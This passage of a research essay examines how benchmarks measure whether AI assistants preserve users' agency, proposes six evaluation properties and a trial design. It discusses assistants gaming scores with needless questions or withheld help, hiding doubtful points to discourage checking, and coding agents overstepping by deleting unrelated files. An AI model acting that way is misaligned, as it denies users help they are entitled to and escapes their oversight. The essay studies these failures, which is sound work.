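Nineteen outside experts then reviewed 18 of the 809 criteria. They considered the example conversations an adequate test in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and considered them inadequate in three. They disagreed most about what it means to help someone learn in steps. When two experts rated the same conversation on this criterion as pass, borderline or fail, they agreed only 44% of the time. Reviewers pointed out that giving step-by-step instructions is not the same as supporting a learner's reasoning. Some of the low scores for learning may therefore come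 from criteria that experts would apply differently.

### Simulated users and model judges

Researchers can run tens of thousands of conversations with simulated users, but the results can depend on which model plays the user. When Sun and colleagues tested their trained programming agent with five models as the user, its proactivity score ranged from 75 to 89.

The evidence on model judges is more reassuring. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the chatbots' replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 agreed with the average human score more closely (0.58) than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.32). But people who disagree this much don't provide a firm standard. The ImpactBench judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83% of the cases reviewed. When it judged the same 240 conversations three times, it was consistent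 in 82.5% of them.

Even with a reliable judge, the way researchers build a test can affect which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 40% on the later version of HumanAgencyBench, far below the two Claude models. But on the criteria that ImpactBench adapted from HumanAgencyBench, GPT-5.6 Terra showed 80% of the helpful behaviours and avoided 62% of the harmful ones, compared with 73% and 47% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 is newer than the two Claude models Sturgeon and colleagues tested, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the tests. ImpactBench also used longer conversations instead of single messages, and graded responses pass or fail instead of awarding points.

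Someone usually writes a simulated user's preferences in advance, so it doesn't form them during the work, the way the librarian might. It also doesn't have to live with the decision or take an exam afterwards.

All these benchmarks score the assistant's behavior, so they can't show how it affects the user. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. The tutor that gave hints in Bastani and colleagues' trial would probably have done well on a test of encouraging learning, yet it did not raise exam marks.

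The failure rates also don't show how often such problems occur in everyday use, because ImpactBench's simulated users were trying to cause them. Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations, found that severe cases were rare.

### High scores for unhelpful behaviour

An assistant can do well on some of these tests by asking unnecessary questions. In HumanAgencyBench, every message that tests clarifying questions leaves out something essential, so a chatbot that questioned every user before helping would lose no points for annoying people whose requests were already complete. Sun and colleagues' proactivity reward similarly gives ten easy questions the same score as one. Their agent did not exploit this when requests were complete, but the complaints about generic questions suggest that the reward did not fully capture what people found tiresome.

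An assistant can also score well by withholding help the user wants. In one HumanAgencyBench example, a woman with early-stage breast cancer has four days to book one of two operations. Her oncologist and therapist disagree, and she begs the chatbot to choose. A chatbot that chooses for her loses at least eight of the ten points. Refusing is easy to defend here, because the chatbot knows little about her and she says she will do whatever it tells her. Sturgeon and colleagues say they assume current chatbots should not make such decisions in a brief exchange. But the scoring makes no exception for someone who has thought carefully and has good reasons to hand over the decision.

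The tests of encouraging learning avoid this problem because the users say they don't want to be told the answer. But the student in ImpactBench wanted the finished essay. Treating that conversation as a failure puts the student's education ahead of the request, which may be right for coursework but would make little sense for a routine letter.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and they warn developers not to train models to maximize those scores. An assistant could score well on both asking questions and deferring decisions if it asked the librarian which year to use for comparison and then refused to give any view on Sunday opening. Such an assistant would suit a librarian who wanted to reach a conclusion alone, but not one who already had a conclusion and wanted to hear the best case against it.

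## Which properties a better measure should track

Tests of support for human agency can reward an assistant that saves the librarian little work, while a count of saved actions can reward one that takes over the decisions that matter. To catch both problems, a measure has to record several things. The following six properties are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested them as a set:

1. How well the result meets the user's goal, including any changes to the goal along the way
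2. The total interaction cost, meaning all the effort of using the assistant
3. Who made the consequential choices
4. How easily the user can stop, redirect or undo the assistant's work
5. How well the user later does the task without help, if they want or need to be able to
6. Whether the assistant did what the user chose to delegate, and no more

Researchers already have ways to measure most of these, but an assistant could do well on any one of them without helping.

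### Results and costs

A better measure should compare the result with the user's latest request, because users often change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 165 website tasks, such as shopping or finding something on a map. Partway through each task, a simulated user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. The agent succeeded only if the outcome matched the revised request. Most models that were never told of the change had a success rate near zero, so carrying out the original request rarely satisfied the revised one.

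Zou and colleagues knew each revised request in advance because they had built it from an existing task. An evaluator can't know the librarian's revised request in advance, but could ask the librarian at the end what the report needed to achieve. People who don't know which assistant the librarian used could then judge the report by that answer.

An assistant could game this by adding goals it has already met. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) split simulated conversations into small requirements and checked how many the final result satisfied. The results satisfied 75.1% of the requirements that assistants introduced and 62.7% of those that users introduced. Without the requirements that assistants introduced and fulfilled in the same turn, their rate was 61.5%. Judges should therefore count only requirements that the user stated or knowingly accepted.

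The total interaction cost determines how much effort the assistant really saved:

$$\text{net saving} = \text{effort alone} - (\text{effort left to the user} + \text{interaction cost})$$

Evaluators can time each part of the interaction cost from screen recordings and convert it into action-equivalents, each equal to the average time per action when the person works alone. The recording has to continue until the task is finished, because a question that takes a minute now may prevent an hour of repairs later. Gori and colleagues point out that mixed-initiative systems like Horvitz's weigh only the immediate costs and benefits of each step.

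The easiest way for an assistant to reduce the time a user spends checking its work is to discourage checking. If it writes a polished draft without flagging the doubtful points, the user will probably check the draft less closely than if it had listed them. An assistant can also shift the checking to the user's colleagues, so a measure of checking time should include theirs.

### Choices and corrections

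Kim and colleagues' tool, CoTrace, records who made the choices in a conversation. It uses a language model to list the requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch on a day trip, and to identify who introduced, revised or deleted each one and whether something the other party wrote or produced led them to do so. In 638 real conversations, users did 75% to 89% of the work of shaping the goals, but the chatbots' share grew as the decisions became more specific.

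The split of new requirements between user and assistant also depends on how specific the user's instructions are. When simulated users gave vaguer instructions, the assistants' share rose from 31% to 70%. In a small study of trip planning, nine of ten participants said seeing an analysis of their conversation made them notice things they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

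CoTrace doesn't identify which of these decisions mattered. An evaluator could find out by changing one choice, producing the result again, and asking the user whether the difference matters. The librarian would probably not care about a different typeface but would care about a different comparison year.

An assistant could get credit for leaving a choice to the user when it asks, "I'll compare with last year, OK?" and the user automatically says yes. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking whether users can describe the alternatives and the likely consequences of accepting or rejecting a recommendation, which would reveal automatic approval.

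Even a user who makes every choice may want to change one later. Zou and colleagues measured how quickly agents adapted to a change by counting the tasks they completed correctly within *k* further actions:

$$SR(k) = \frac{\text{tasks completed within } k \text{ actions of the change}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

After the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten more actions and 55% within 30. Newer models would probably do better, but the score is still useful for comparing them. However, the score counts the agent's actions, not the user's. The new messages also never invalidated the agent's earlier work, so these tasks didn't test undoing it.

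A harder test would let the assistant finish the attendance tables before the librarian switches to another year. The evaluator would record how much effort the switch takes and whether the librarian's other edits are preserved. The evaluator could also tell the assistant to stop at a random moment and count the steps it takes afterwards.

An assistant could pass such tests with an undo button that restores the document but can't recall an email the assistant has sent. It could also ask for confirmation before every step, so that there is never much to undo. Measuring the user's effort would show how much work those confirmations take.

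### Later performance and the limits of delegation

To measure what users can do without help, evaluators need to test them on a new task some time after they stop using the assistant. The timing can change the result. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 young beginners learned to program with or without AI. Those with AI did much better during the lessons, but no better or worse on a test straight afterwards. A week later, they were marginally better at modifying code.

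*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses a less obtrusive method. As students worked through maths problems, roughly one in every 30 items was a randomly assigned question about earlier material. In answers given under supervision, with AI banned, students remembered less of the kinds of material that AI can easily handle if AI had been available while they were learning it.

An assistant can easily score well on later performance by being unhelpful. If it is so bad that people do everything themselves, they will probably do as well on the later test as people who never had it. The score is therefore useful only alongside the net saving.

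To measure whether the assistant kept to what the user delegated, an evaluator could ask users before they start which parts of the task they want to hand over. The evaluator would then count two kinds of mistakes: things the assistant did that the user had not delegated, and delegated work that it handed back.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, show that a test of whether an assistant stays within its limits can mislead if the request states those limits. They gave coding agents harmless requests and checked whether the agents did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it could touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. Most users don't write out such limits, so the evaluator should record them separately and give the assistant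 an ordinary request. An assistant might also get around the test by asking at the start for permission to do everything, since almost any action would then count as delegated.

### How the proposal compares with published metrics

Ding and colleagues propose eight metrics of whether an agent preserves a person's agency over time. They want evaluators to report these separately, alongside measures of whether the agent does its job. Several of the properties have close counterparts there or in HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues:

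| Proposed property | Ding and colleagues | HumanAgencyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Result judged against the user's goal | Measured separately | Ask clarifying questions (partly) |
| Total interaction cost | None | None |
| Who made the consequential choices | Autonomy; informed decisions | Defer important decisions |
| Stopping, redirecting and undoing | Correction; reversibility | None |
| Later unaided performance | Capability; over-reliance | Encourage learning |
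| Fit with what the user delegated | Boundaries and consent | None |

The main property to add is the total work of using an agent. Ding and colleagues suggest timing corrections, but none of their metrics adds up all of that work. A measure without this total could favor an assistant that protects the user's agency by making them do nearly everything.

The proposal leaves out some things the published metrics include, such as whether an agent draws people away from friends and family. That matters a great deal for a companion chatbot but much less for a program that helps write a report.

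### Rescoring the two assistants

The two assistants that cut the librarian's work on the report from 100 actions to 40 both scored 60%, although one let the librarian choose the comparison year and the recommendation and the other made both choices itself.

Suppose the report would take the librarian 100 minutes alone, so one action-equivalent is one minute. Reading and checking take 15 minutes if the assistant left the choices open. If the assistant made the choices itself, the librarian spends 25 minutes reading the draft and working out where the comparison came from, then 20 more having the tables and the paragraphs that depend on them redone. These figures are invented, and they leave out the time spent instructing and waiting, which is assumed to be the same for both assistants.

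| | Left the choices to the librarian | Made both choices |
|---|---|---|
| Effort alone | 100 | 100 |
| Actions left to the librarian | 40 | 40 |
| Reading, checking and repair | 15 | 45 |
| **Net saving** | **45** | **15** |

The new score separates the assistants, but only because the librarian checked the draft. If they had accepted it unread, the assistant that made both choices would have a net saving of 60 and come out ahead. Even a complete record of the user's effort can therefore favour an assistant that takes over, as long as the user doesn't notice. The other five properties need their own scores, which are also invented here:

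| | Left the choices to the librarian | Made both choices |
|---|---|---|
| Report meets the librarian's final goal | Yes | Yes, after repair |
| Consequential choices the librarian made | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Librarian can switch years without losing other edits | Yes | No |
| Flaws found in another report two weeks later, without help | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Choices the assistant made without permission | 0 | 2 |

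The librarian made only one of the two choices with the second assistant. They replaced the comparison year during the repair but never reconsidered the recommendation.

Converting these rows into actions and subtracting them would be tidier, but it would let saved effort offset choices made without permission. Suppose a designer deducts 10 actions for each such choice. The assistant that made both choices loses 20. But if it also takes over 10 of the remaining 40 actions, and the librarian accepts the draft unread, it scores 70 − 20, or 50. That beats the 45 of the assistant that left the choices open. The extra formatting it saved makes up for the two decisions, although the librarian never agreed to that trade.

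Owens and colleagues' betting experiment showed that people differ widely in how much they would pay for control, so no single weighting of time against control would suit everyone either. Anyone choosing between the two assistants still has to weigh one against the other, but separate scores let them make that judgment themselves.

### A trial that measures all six

A randomized trial could show whether the extra scores reveal anything that saved effort misses. Researchers could recruit people whose jobs include writing short reports with a recommendation. Everyone would first write one without AI, to measure their starting ability, and say which parts of the work they would like to delegate and which skills they want or need to keep. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of three groups:

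- No help beyond their usual tools
- An assistant that completes the report
- An assistant that does the routine work and hands back the consequential choices

Both assistants should use the same model and have the same information. Otherwise a difference between them could come from accuracy, as it might have in Bastani and colleagues' trial of two maths tutors.

Parts of this design have precedents. *Human Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that runs a task and asks people to make the decisions that shape the result. People performed better with it, but not because they did more of the work. *Althea* (2026) compares two fact-checking assistants that do different amounts of the user's thinking. It also includes people who check claims without an assistant and people who check nothing, and it measures the effects again about ten days later.

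During the task, the researchers would log all the time and effort the interaction takes, including the time colleagues spend reviewing the report. At a random point, they would ask some participants to change a requirement, to see how easily they can redirect the work.

Two weeks later, everyone would review a new report without AI. The report would contain planted flaws, such as a comparison with a year when the building was closed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a similar delay of 7 to 14 days for tests of fact-checking, and warns that a test after one week can't establish effects that last for months. Its protocol also has an immediate test, which some participants skip because taking it could affect how they do later.

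The last step is to ask about regret, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this should wait until people know how things turned out. In the study, 200 people used shopping chatbots to choose products that had to meet a given requirement. One chatbot had been trained with rewards for answers that seemed satisfying at the time, and the other with rewards for answers that still seemed satisfying after a simulated outcome.

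| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The researchers measured regret by whether buyers returned the product. A rating at the end of the conversation would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots.

Regret about a library's opening hours wouldn't show up as a returned purchase, so the trial would have to ask about it directly. After a month or two, the researchers could show participants a list of the choices in their report and ask whether they would want each one made the same way again. They would need the list because people can't regret a choice they never knew about. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when a user expressed it to Claude in the same conversation, so they probably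 missed a lot of it. The group without AI should answer too, since people also regret decisions they made alone.

The trial would need about 175 people in each of its three groups, or 525 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more to allow for people dropping out. If the assistant that completes the report saved the most effort and did no worse on the other scores, saved effort would be a good enough measure for this kind of work.

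### Objections

Six scores are harder to optimize than one, because training usually needs a single reward and the scores can favor different assistants, such as when one saves more effort and another leaves the user more of the choices. But a developer can look for the largest net saving among assistants that meet a minimum standard on everything else. The assistant that made both of the librarian's choices would fail the standard for delegation, however much formatting it did. Ding and colleagues similarly say that in high-stakes uses, a good average should not make up for a severe failure of consent or reversibility. Sun and colleagues' agent is also evidence that training on three goals at once need not make an agent much worse at the task.

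Someone still has to set the minimum standards, and people will disagree about them. Using more scores also creates more chances to design one badly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks, only 16% of which had themselves been statistically tested. These are good reasons to test the six measures before training on them, but weaker reasons to combine the results into one number. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compare their reports to nutrition labels, which people can use without combining the amounts of salt and sugar into a single score.

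A different objection is that protecting people's skills can be paternalistic. A librarian who never wants to make another attendance table shouldn't have to practise. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI which replaces the user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering the user, even if the aim is to help. Deciding which skills a person ought to keep could be such a judgment. The proposal therefore counts later performance only where the user wants or needs it. Some needs come from other people, such as patients who rely on a doctor to notice when the software is wrong. In those cases, a hospital or regulator can set the requirement openly, instead of leaving an assistant to impose it by withholding help.

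A student may want to learn algebra this year and also want the answer tonight. One compromise is to let the student choose in advance how much help to get, and change the setting later if they insist. There should also be evidence that holding back help helps students learn, since otherwise they make an extra effort for nothing. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial by Gan and colleagues in which guided use of AI raised students' unaided test scores by 0.86 standard deviations. In another trial, by Franco and colleagues, students with guided AI did no better than those without AI.

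The third objection is that saved effort is a good enough measure for chores. That is true of many chores, such as finding a folder, where testing how well people do without help two weeks later would waste time. Ding and colleagues similarly suggest that a low-risk scheduling assistant needs strong protections for consent and reversibility but only light testing of the user's skills.

It is hard to know in advance what counts as a chore. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, finds that how far the user drives the work depends on the user's behavior as well as the task. Formatting a report may be a chore for a librarian and part of the craft for a designer. A chore can also stop being one partway through. Clearing out old files needs little thought until the agent deletes some that the user never mentioned, and a count of saved actions would include those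 deletions as work saved.
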